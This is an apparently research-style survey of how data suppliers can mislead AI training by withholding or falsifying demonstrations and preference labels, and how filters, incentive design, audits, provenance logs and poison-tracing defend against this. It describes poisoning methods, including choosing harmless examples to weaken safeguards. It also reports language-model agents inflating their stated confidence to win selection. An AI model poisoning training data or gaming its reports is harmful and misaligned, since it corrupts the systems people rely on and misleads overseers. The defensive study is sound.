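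A developer could set a high tolerance near a ward, where a missed rule could kill somebody, and a low one in ordinary corridors, where a false rule only wastes time. But the developer would need to know in advance which places are likely to be dangerous, and was using demonstrations partly to find that out.

### When honest and dishonest data look alike

More sophisticated statistics can't remove this difficulty. Suppose one group of couriers always avoids the dock and another uses it freely. The dock may be open and the first group pretending that it is closed, or it may be closed and the second group staging violations. The recordings could be identical in both cases. A filter that uses only the recordings would then give the same answer in both, so it would be wrong in one of them.

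Siding with the larger group helps only if most of the data on the disputed task are honest. If a supplier provides most of the pharmacy trips, a filter that removes unusual examples would remove the honest dock trips.

The developer needs some information that the supplier does not control. A manager could confirm that the dock is open, or a trusted employee could record a few trips. The trusted data must cover the disputed place. Digital signatures can help show who made a recording, but not why the courier took the long way round.

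### Finding what is missing

A filter can only remove examples, so it can't bring back trips that a supplier has withheld. The developer has to obtain new evidence to correct the omission.

One approach is to set coverage targets before recording starts. These should count only situations in which breaking the rule would have an advantage. If people use a route on 12% of trips when it is open, there is less than a 1% chance that 37 unselected trips would all avoid it by accident. A hospital could therefore ask for at least 37 trips between each pair of departments. For a language model, developers might set a target number of refusals for each forbidden subject and each way of asking, counting only requests that the model does not already refuse.

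The developer can also let the learning software request demonstrations, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. The software uses the demonstrations so far to draw several plausible maps of the forbidden area. It finds the least certain point on each map's boundary, then chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path would touch the boundary near that point. Someone demonstrates the trip, and the software updates its maps.

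In simulations, this beat choosing starts and goals at random. The figures below show the share of test points that the software correctly marked as allowed or forbidden.

| Simulated task | Chosen requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 1 | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 2 | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 3 | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Flying robot with four rotors | 99.19% | 94.23% |

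The demonstrators were honest and close to optimal, so these results show that requests can fill gaps efficiently, but not that they work against a supplier who is hiding something. If the hospital asked the supplier of the courier recordings for a trip from the pharmacy to the laundry, an honest courier would walk round the ward and reveal the rule. A courier who walked through the ward would be recorded breaking the rule, and if the supplier refused the request, the hospital would know where to look.

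Requests also need some human supervision. In the experiments, the software treated a start or goal point as safe enough if it estimated at least a 55% chance that the point was allowed, or in one case 30%. A hospital would want someone to check such a point before sending a courier there.

Using several suppliers helps if they record the same tasks. If one supplier's couriers never use the dock in 50 pharmacy trips and another's use it in 35 of 50, the difference is obvious, although it doesn't show which supplier is right. A second supplier can also fill a gap left by the first. Giving each supplier different routes loses both advantages. The suppliers also have to be independent. Couriers at two firms may both fear that a robot will replace them, and two vendors who generate refusals with the same language model may both miss the cases it misses.

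Some prohibitions don't need demonstrations, because the people in charge can write them down. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) tests a version of this for preference data. For each comparison, the system records facts about the request and the two answers, such as the topic, whether the framing is historical and whether the answer gives a specific method. The system then applies eight written rules to choose the better answer. Two separate implementations of the rules agreed on all 5,120 possible combinations of topic and other attributes. The experimenters could use the stored record to reproduce all 465 preference labels they had kept.

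With so few rules, a person can read the whole list and notice that one is false or missing. A supplier could still record false facts, for instance by listing a harmless question about back pain under a dangerous topic. The rules would then produce the wrong label, and anyone who reapplied them to the same facts would get the same result. The experiment did not establish that the recorded facts or the resulting labels agree with human judgement, so someone would still need to check a sample by hand. That check is easier than judging a bare preference, because the inspector can see which fact led to the label.

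## Can demonstrators be given a reason to be honest?

A developer who relies on filters and robust training takes a supplier's behaviour as given, but can also try to change what the supplier gains by cheating. Whether that works depends on what the supplier wants. A self-interested supplier wants the system to follow a rule that suits them, while a saboteur wants it to fail. A developer can often design the learning method so that a self-interested supplier gains nothing by lying, but a saboteur will stop only if the penalty outweighs what the damage is worth to them. Most of the evidence consists of proofs about people who misreport their preferences. The work on withholding evidence comes largely from economics, so it applies to demonstrations only indirectly.

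A demonstrator who shares the system's goal needs no extra incentive to teach it well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples would be worth 0.02 more than making one of each, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore makes one of each.

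### Why a median removes the temptation to exaggerate

A method is strategyproof if no contributor can get a result they like better by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. Suppose five people each say how strict a chatbot should be, and their true preferences are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The developer could set the strictness to the mean of the reports or to their median, the middle report.

| Report of the person who prefers 6 | Mean | Median |
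|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

This person can get exactly the strictness they want under the mean by reporting 16. Exaggerating changes nothing under the median, and a report below 4 moves the result the wrong way. The median gives people no reason to misreport if each person has one favourite level and likes the result less the further it is from that level.

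The median also limits what a saboteur can do, though it doesn't make the saboteur more honest. If a saboteur replaces the person who prefers 2, and the saboteur reports 100, the median rises only to 5, while the mean rises to 23.6. But three saboteurs among the five could set the median wherever they liked.

### Labellers who pretend to object

Honesty is harder to secure when preference data involve many features at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labellers become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues model this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Each labeller in the model attaches a weight to every feature of an output and values the output at the weighted sum of its features. The developer gives each labeller a fixed set of comparisons.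 An honest labeller chooses according to their true weights, with some randomness, and a strategic one chooses as if they had other weights. The developer wants the system that gives labellers the highest average value.

One of their examples has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the answers are scored on two features, brevity and medical detail. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on detail. One labeller cares only about brevity and the other only about detail.

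| Reports | Total value of A | Total value of B | System gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | A |
| Brevity labeller pretends to dislike detail | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | B |

The lie raises the brevity labeller's value from 1/2 to 3/4 and cuts the other labeller's from 1/2 to 0. The brevity labeller did not mind medical detail but taught the system to avoid it, which is close to a false prohibition.

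Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case for one of them, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all the value to everyone else while gaining very little. The labeller does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

With k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, when voters may rank the options in any order, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose five labellers could all be nearly content with one compromise, but the rule follows a labeller whose favourite is worthless to the other four. The group then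 gets about a fifth of the value it could have had. The theorem does not apply to the median in the strictness example, because that example restricts what people may prefer.

### The median method and its assumptions

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction to build a method that is approximately strategyproof:

1. The software estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
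2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Because the weights are uncertain, it considers every set of medians that the margins of error allow.
4. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable set.

If labellers could state their weights directly, lying would never help. The software has to estimate the weights, and an error can turn a feature that people like into one they appear to dislike, which leaves some room for manipulation. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most

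constant × κ × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of comparisons per labeller, d is the number of features, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

The system's shortfall from the best average value has two parts. The first is roughly proportional to √(d/k), so it shrinks as the number of labellers, k, grows. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

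The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently. That seems doubtful for refusals, because a refusal removes an answer's brevity, detail and every other feature at once. The guarantee also assumes that labellers do not choose the comparisons. A vendor who supplies both the comparisons and the labels could leave a subject out, which would make κ large or leave no evidence about that subject.

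### Later work on strategyproof learning

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary preference learning, which pools everyone's labels. It shows that, on average, the trained model affects people as if it answered each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, without randomness, this is strategyproof, because a vote records only which answer a labeller prefers, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. If labellers are less consistent, the result holds only approximately.

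This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which concern methods that estimate how strongly each labeller feels. But following a random person ignores strength of feeling, so if 95 people mildly prefer an answer that would seriously harm five others, it will usually produce the harmful answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such a rule has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where such strong minorities did not arise. Their result for pooled labels also requires the training questions to resemble those the system will face, and a supplier who chooses the questions can prevent this.

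The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) is not strictly strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

### Paying for accuracy

A developer who can eventually check the truth can reward accurate contributors. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report how likely it is that, for example, a road is congested. Sensors in the road later show whether they were right. After each round, the platform updates a worker's influence:

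new weight = old weight × [1 − α × (report − outcome)²]

The outcome is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if not, and α controls how fast weights fall. A worker who believes the chance of congestion is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.28 if they report 80%, so honesty preserves the most influence. Cruder rules can reward exaggeration. If the platform gave full weight when the report was within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight when it was within 0.5, and none beyond that, the same worker would double their expected weight by reporting 80%.

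Hao and Duan prove that their method's average performance approaches that of the best single worker over time, while the median may never catch up. But a prohibition can't be checked against a sensor reading, as road conditions can. A hospital could instead ask its infection-control team about a sample of routes, though the incentive to be honest would be only as good as that sample.

Rewards for accuracy can also compete with other rewards. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models stated their confidence in an answer. When they gained only from being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. A reward for accuracy reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. A data vendor paid for accuracy faces a similar conflict if it also wants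 the next contract.

When nobody can check the truth, developers could use peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among payment schemes for honest feedback. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty could also have been stable. For example, couriers who had all agreed to avoid the loading dock would predict one another perfectly and be paid in full.

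### What a buyer can infer from silence

Omission is harder to discourage because the supplier makes no false statement. Economists call the general problem disclosure. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a sceptical buyer can force sellers to reveal what they know. Milgrom's version is in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five vendors have recordings that cover 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the routes on which hospital staff follow some rule. Each can prove its figure but cannot fake a higher one, and the hospital pays more for higher expected coverage.

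| Vendors still silent | Coverage the hospital expects from a silent vendor | Vendors who gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | 60% | 80% and 100% |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 20%, 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | None |

In the end, only the worst vendor stays silent, so buyers can tell that a silent vendor is the worst. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. Its main conditions are that disclosure costs nothing, the seller always has the information, and the buyer knows the seller has it (Duke University lecture slides, 2025).

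Suppose a supplier withholds the detours that would reveal the ban on the isolation ward. A sceptical hospital could treat every route as closed unless the recordings show couriers using it. Leaving out the detours would then no longer lead the robot to enter the ward, and a supplier who wanted a useful robot would have a reason to show every permitted route. But a supplier who wanted the robot to learn a false ban on the dock could leave out every recording of couriers using it. Instead of assuming that unshown routes are closed, the hospital would do better to refuse payment for any batch of recordings that misses its coverage targets.

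### When silence proves little

The argument weakens if the supplier may have no evidence to show. Suppose half the vendors never measured their coverage, which averages 60%. Vendors that know they cover only 20% or 40% can then stay silent and be mistaken for vendors that never measured. The hospital would expect about 51% coverage from a silent vendor, so neither the 20% nor the 40% vendor would gain by revealing its figure. Similarly, if a courier firm says privacy rules kept its cameras away from the ward, the hospital can't tell whether the firm is withholding footage.

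Disclosure costs have a similar effect. If proving coverage costs as much as the hospital would pay for 15 extra percentage points, the 40% vendor stays silent, because proof would raise the hospital's estimate by only ten points. Buying from more suppliers doesn't necessarily help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, each sender may reveal less because others are revealing, and the receiver can be worse off. When concealment is costly instead, having more senders can lead each to reveal more.

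The most serious difficulty is that the buyer may not know what evidence could exist. In *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), a principal can threaten the harshest available punishment for any incomplete report, which secures full disclosure if the principal knows what a complete report would contain. If a hospital could list every rule and the journeys that reveal it, it would hardly need to infer rules from demonstrations. It can still list journeys between departments without knowing the rules, but it may not think to ask for night-time trips or journeys with infectious samples.

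*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine-learning version of this problem. US college applicants may take the SAT, the ACT or both, and someone who took both can hide the worse score. The college can't tell that person from someone who took only one test. In the paper's example, the college would ideally accept applicants who took only the ACT and scored high, and reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because the second group would hide their SAT scores. With the example's numbers, the classifier with the fewest errors rejects both groups, including the honest applicants who took only the ACT.

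In this study, a classifier is truthful if hiding information never improves the result. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could ensure this by rejecting anyone who withheld a score. The study assumes that the training data are honest and that people withhold information only when the finished system judges them, whereas a dishonest supplier distorts the training itself. A developer could still apply the idea to deliveries of training data by making sure that a vendor never gains from handing over fewer of its recordings.

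### Audits and liability

An audit deters a supplier who cares about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a hospital re-records five of 50 journeys, chosen at random, with its own staff. A vendor who distorted one journey has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed ten times the gain to deter them. A vendor who distorted 20 would almost certainly be caught. Audits are therefore weakest against narrow distortions, which also need the least false data. A penalty is even less likely if the vendor can blame a gap on privacy or carelessness.

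A penalty of £600,000 would be enough to deter a vendor who stands to gain £50,000 by skimping on difficult recordings. If the vendor owned a stake in a competitor and expected to gain £5 million from the robot's failure, the penalty would have to exceed £50 million. A vendor with assets of £2 million couldn't pay that, so the threat wouldn't deter it.

Heavier liability can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, higher damages or a higher chance of detection lead the seller to disclose less often. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation are less suspicious of silence. No published research seems to examine whether the same happens with suppliers of training data, whose omissions may injure people other than the buyer.

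### Competitors who gain from the damage

Dorner and colleagues study competitors who train a model together while each benefits from the others' mistakes. In the simplest version, they jointly estimate an average, and each participant's payoff is

average error of the others − λ × own error

A participant with a small λ cares mostly about harming the others. Each participant can add noise to what it sends, which up to a point is equivalent to hiding a random part of its data. Without penalties, no outcome in which everyone's distortion is finite is stable, because somebody always gains by distorting more.

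One proposed remedy charges each participant C times the squared distance between its contribution and the average contribution, then shares the money among the others. If everyone is honest, the expected net payment is zero. With N participants, honesty is stable when C is greater than 1/[(N − 1)² − 1], which is 1/15 for five participants. In experiments on recognising handwriting and judging the tone of tweets, participants also did best by adding almost no noise when the penalty was large enough.

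The required charge rises in proportion to how much the cheat values the damage. If one of the five valued it ten times as much as the formula assumes, C would have to exceed 10/15, and the developer would have to know this in advance. The charge also falls on anyone far from the average, so if most suppliers had agreed to avoid the dock, the honest one would pay the most.

Dorner and colleagues also tried a penalty without money, in which participants who look suspicious receive a less accurate version of the shared result. They later corrected the proof, adding the condition that participants must rely on the shared result at least a little. A participant who ignores it, such as a saboteur who never intends to use the hospital's robot, loses nothing when the result gets worse and can distort the data without limit.

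All these penalties also require an agreement the developer can enforce. A laboratory that copies a competitor's model without permission has no contract for honest demonstrations, and it could not complain about dishonest ones without admitting the copying. A developer with a contract can at least make sure that no supplier who would gain a lot from the system's failure provides all the evidence about any one rule.

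## What can provenance checks establish?

A developer who wants to penalise a supplier for misleading demonstrations has to show who supplied them and what happened to them afterwards. Provenance records can establish both fairly well. They are less reliable for showing that recordings are missing, and they can't show that a supplier chose the recordings in good faith. Researchers and security agencies designed most provenance tools to deal with false or altered data, so the evidence about selected demonstrations is indirect.

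| Question about the data | Tool that helps | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied them? | Digital signature | Who is really behind the name |
| Has anyone altered them? | Hash or digital signature | What happened before the supplier signed |
| Are they complete? | Numbered, chained log | Anything the supplier never logged |
| Are they honest? | None of these | Why the demonstrators acted as they did |

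### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. Changing one pixel of a video produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

A digital signature connects the hash to a person or firm. Suppose the haulage company from the earlier example, whose logs train an automated dispatcher, signs the recording of a trip:

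1. The company's software computes the recording's hash.
2. The software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds, to produce the signature.
3. The developer receives the recording and the signature, and computes the hash again.
4. The developer uses the company's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature fits that hash.

If the check fails, either the recording has changed or somebody else signed it. The developer also has to know that the public key belongs to the company. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, usually confirms this. A successful check doesn't establish what happened before the company signed, so the signature would be valid even if the company had staged the trip.

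The same method works for preference data if the signature covers the request, both answers and the recorded choice. Anyone who later flips the label makes the signature invalid. But if a labeller thinks an answer is good and still marks the refusal as better, the record will have a valid signature.

Signing standards also exist for finished files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a specification for signing a list of hashes covering every file in a model, so that a buyer can tell if anyone has swapped one. This protects the model after training but doesn't show which data went into it. Content credentials attach signed information about origin and edits to a photo, video or other file. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends content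 credentials but notes that they can't show whether the content is true.

### A log that shows gaps

Signing each recording separately doesn't reveal a missing one. For that, the company needs a log in which every entry has a number and depends on the entry before it:

entry hash = H(entry number, recording's hash, previous entry's hash)

Here H is the hash function. If somebody deletes or changes entry 412, entry 413 and everything after it no longer fit. But the company keeps the log, so it could quietly rebuild everything from entry 412 onwards. To rule this out, it sends the developer the number and hash of the latest entry every evening. After that, it can't rewrite an earlier day without contradicting what it sent.

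Suppose the company records 1,000 trips and later hands over the log and 940 recordings. The developer hashes the recordings, matches them to the log and finds 60 entries with no recording. If each entry gives the planned distance, the developer might see that 55 of the missing trips were long. The early stops on those trips would have taught the dispatcher the legal limit on driving hours. The developer can ask for the missing trips or refuse to pay.

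The log shows only what the company put into it:

| What the company did | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Logged 1,000 trips and handed over 940 | 60 entries without recordings |
| Edited ten recordings after logging them | Ten hashes that don't match |
| Rebuilt the log without the 60 trips | Hashes that contradict the ones sent earlier |
| Recorded 1,060 trips but logged 1,000 | No gap |
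| Switched off the camera on 60 trips | No gap |
| Gave drivers only short trips while recording | No gap |

With a daily commitment, the company has until the evening to decide which trips to leave out. It would have less room to choose if it had to send an entry when each trip started, before anyone knew whether the driver would stop early.

Independent records can reveal trips that the company never recorded or logged. If customers signed for 1,060 deliveries and the log has 1,000, the developer knows the log is incomplete. But if the company gave its drivers only short trips, the deliveries, the log and the recordings all match. The long trips that would have shown the rule never took place, so the developer could discover the problem only by noticing their absence and asking for some. Similarly, a hospital could receive a complete log of trips by couriers who had all agreed to avoid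 an open loading dock.

### Tracing damage to its source

When a trained system misbehaves, an investigator may want to know which examples caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with one wrong answer and clear innocent examples in groups:

1. The software estimates how each training example affected the model, and divides the examples into two groups with similar effects.
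2. It makes a copy of the model unlearn one of the groups.
3. If the copy is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, that group did not cause it, and the software sets the group aside.
4. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't clear any more.

In tests on systems that classify images or detect malicious software, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The most effective countermeasure tested lowered these rates by less than four percentage points. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

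Shan and colleagues assume that the investigator has the model, all the training data and the exact input that triggered the failure, and that at most half the data are poisoned. Their method identifies training examples, so the investigator still needs provenance records to find out who supplied them.

It also works much less well on language models that complete code. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, found that it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack. Their own method missed at most 3%. In it, a language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in the bad output. The software then picks the 500 training files most similar to the unsafe code, and the language model judges whether each one does the same thing. This takes under a minute and costs about $0.33 per bad output.

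One test of the method used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The software found nearly all 20 but also flagged 40 clean files. Gao and colleagues correctly report a false positive rate that rounds to zero, but about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean, which makes the method's accuracy less impressive to a supplier who might be accused. They also warn that somebody could fabricate a bad output to trigger an investigation, and suggest that a person review the reports.

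The best method seems to depend on the kind of attack. In a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traced a trigger phrase to the poisoned examples almost perfectly. Methods based on gradients, which measure how training on an example would change the model, did poorly. When many participants train a model together, an investigator may care more about finding the participants behind an attack than the poisoned examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this.

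Examples that look harmless can have harmful effects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen for their effect on the model, raised the success rate of attacks on its safeguards to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. This is some of the closest evidence that a supplier could weaken real prohibitions by choosing among harmless examples, though the experimenters used the model's gradients to choose them.

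Reddy and colleagues use gradients to search for such examples on a much larger scale, and can process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. They removed the 20% whose effect most resembled that of unsafe answers. Training models on the rest lowered the success rate of one type of attack by up to 22%.

But this kind of search can't reliably distinguish examples that cause harm from those that don't. The researchers tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They compared the insecure examples with closely matched secure ones, scoring each by how closely its effect resembled that of the models' harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. The examples removed from the large dataset included many arithmetic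 word problems. A vendor who supplied those may have weakened the model's safeguards without doing anything wrong.

Tracing helps least when the supplier has only withheld examples. If the recordings of couriers using the loading dock are missing, the software might trace the error to the corridor trips, because those taught the robot to avoid the dock. Those trips are all genuine, and some may come from honest couriers. If the missing trips are the detours round the isolation ward, there may be no example to trace the error to.

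### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer can mislead people about training data too. In 2023, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* observed that developers usually described their fine-tuning and reward-modelling data in general terms that nobody could verify. A hospital buying a courier robot might want proof that the robot's makers trained it on the recordings of detours round the ward.

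Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a procedure a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then makes three kinds of check:

1. The developer must have derived the model's random starting point and the order of the examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example changes both, so a developer can't train the model first and look for a more respectable dataset afterwards.
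2. Models usually predict text better just after training on it. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows this improvement on the examples that the developer says came just before it.
3. The auditor repeats suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The second check also gives a rough upper limit on how many examples the developer skipped:

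share skipped ≤ share of claimed examples with little improvement / share of unseen examples with little improvement

Suppose the auditor defines "little improvement" so that 10% of unseen examples meet the definition. If 2% of the claimed examples meet it, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the claimed examples. The auditor would use this limit to decide which stretches of training to repeat, since a high limit doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

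Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, a small early language model. The second check could distinguish honest training from training that skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch. With a sample of 1% of the examples, their new checks used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting the computing needed to repeat parts of the training.

The tools are much worse at detecting data that the developer added but didn't report. The auditor can't test the model's memory of undisclosed examples, and has to rely on repeating the part of training that used them. Small additions can escape detection, so the 20 false refusals that blocked a narrow subject in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment would probably go unnoticed.

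The procedure doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during training. It might suit a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. If a compromised toolkit flipped labels during training, as in Entezami and Naseh's scenario, an auditor who repeated the training with clean software should get a different result. But the auditor needs access to the developer's confidential data and model, and Choi and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee that their checks will catch a clever cheat. Even a perfect proof that the developer used the dataset wouldn't show whether its examples were chosen and labeled honestly.

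### Official guidance

The NSA guidance explicitly covers demonstrations and preference labels. It recommends signing the datasets used for initial training, fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The supplier or developer should sign the original version, and anyone who changes it should sign the change. It also recommends a signed log that people can add to but not edit. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

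The provenance checks in the guidance are recommendations, not legal duties. They would help an organisation find out whether anyone had altered data after receiving it, but they are less help with data that a supplier never delivered. The guidance says that training data should represent all the relevant information on a topic, but it doesn't ask suppliers to commit to a log before choosing what to hand over.

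The guidance also advises developers to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. The experiments on false refusals suggest that this works mainly if the clean data cover the same subject.

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary. A company that closely followed the taxonomy's definition of poisoning could overlook a supplier who only withheld examples.

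### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their providers must include, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" that try to manipulate the training data. The same paragraph begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A vendor under contract is authorised to supply data, so it is unclear whether the duty covers a vendor that selects the data dishonestly. The article doesn't mention demonstrations or preference labels separately, but both are training data.

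Article 10 comes closer to addressing omission. The version adopted in 2024 requires the data for high-risk systems to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the systems' intended purpose. It also requires providers to consider where the data came from and to identify relevant gaps. An AI haulage dispatcher trained on data with no early stops might fail these requirements if it counted as high-risk, even if nobody had left the stops out on purpose.

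Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Example refusals and preference data appear to fall within this wording, but a summary doesn't let an outsider check individual examples, let alone find a missing one.

In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated July 8, says that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance harder than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.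 Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Since December 2, 2026, the amending law has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, including some systems whose makers have not taken adequate precautions. The law's introduction lists "data cleaning" and "refusal training" among the possible precautions. A developer might have a legal problem if a vendor left out refusals on these subjects and nobody noticed.

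### False names, privacy and cost

Shan and colleagues argue that tracing can deter attackers, because they have to escape every investigation while the investigator needs to succeed only once. This argument is persuasive for a vendor who inserts false examples and wants to stay in business, but less so for one who withholds genuine examples, since an investigator who finds the gap still has to prove a motive. Records still help narrow down the explanations. If the haulage company's log lists a trip and the company can show that it delivered the recording, the developer can't blame the company for the gap.

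A signature also identifies a key, not necessarily the person who benefits. A vendor could set up several firms, each with a valid certificate, and sell the same misleading data through all of them. Anthropic's report of thousands of fraudulent accounts used for distillation suggests that a determined organisation can obtain many false identities. If one owner controlled three of a developer's five supposedly independent suppliers, a false prohibition could look like the majority view. Checking ownership or requiring a deposit from new suppliers would make this scheme more expensive, but would keep out some honest suppliers.

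Provenance checks reduce honest contributors' privacy. If couriers have to sign their recordings, an employer can see who took each detour and how long it took. Labellers may not want their names attached to judgements about politics or sex. A vendor can replace names with code numbers and keep the list that links the two, but then the developer has to trust the vendor about who the contributors are.

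Privacy can also conflict with completeness. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a recording, the hospital can delete the video and keep its entry in the log. The entry shows that a recording existed, but not whether the stated reason for deleting it is true. It may still count as personal data if it reveals when and where the patient was filmed.

Hashing a file costs almost nothing, but managing keys, keeping logs, obtaining certificates and answering auditors is expensive. The NSA guidance says buyers should strongly consider requiring formal certification that data are free from known compromised material. A large vendor can spread that cost over many contracts, while a small courier firm may decide not to seek certification. If small firms drop out, the remaining vendors control more of the evidence about each rule, which makes a false prohibition easier to plant.

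Many large image datasets are lists of web links, and someone who buys an expired web address can change what its link leads to. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough addresses to poison one such dataset might cost as little as $60. A hash made when the curator compiled the list would reveal the change. But data that a program gathers by crawling the web have no trusted original to be compared with.

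Distilled data have a similar problem. A laboratory that copies a competitor's model can record each answer it receives, but it can't expect the competitor to sign them. Even a signature would show only that the answer came from the competitor's model, not whether the competitor had altered the answer to make it a poor training example.
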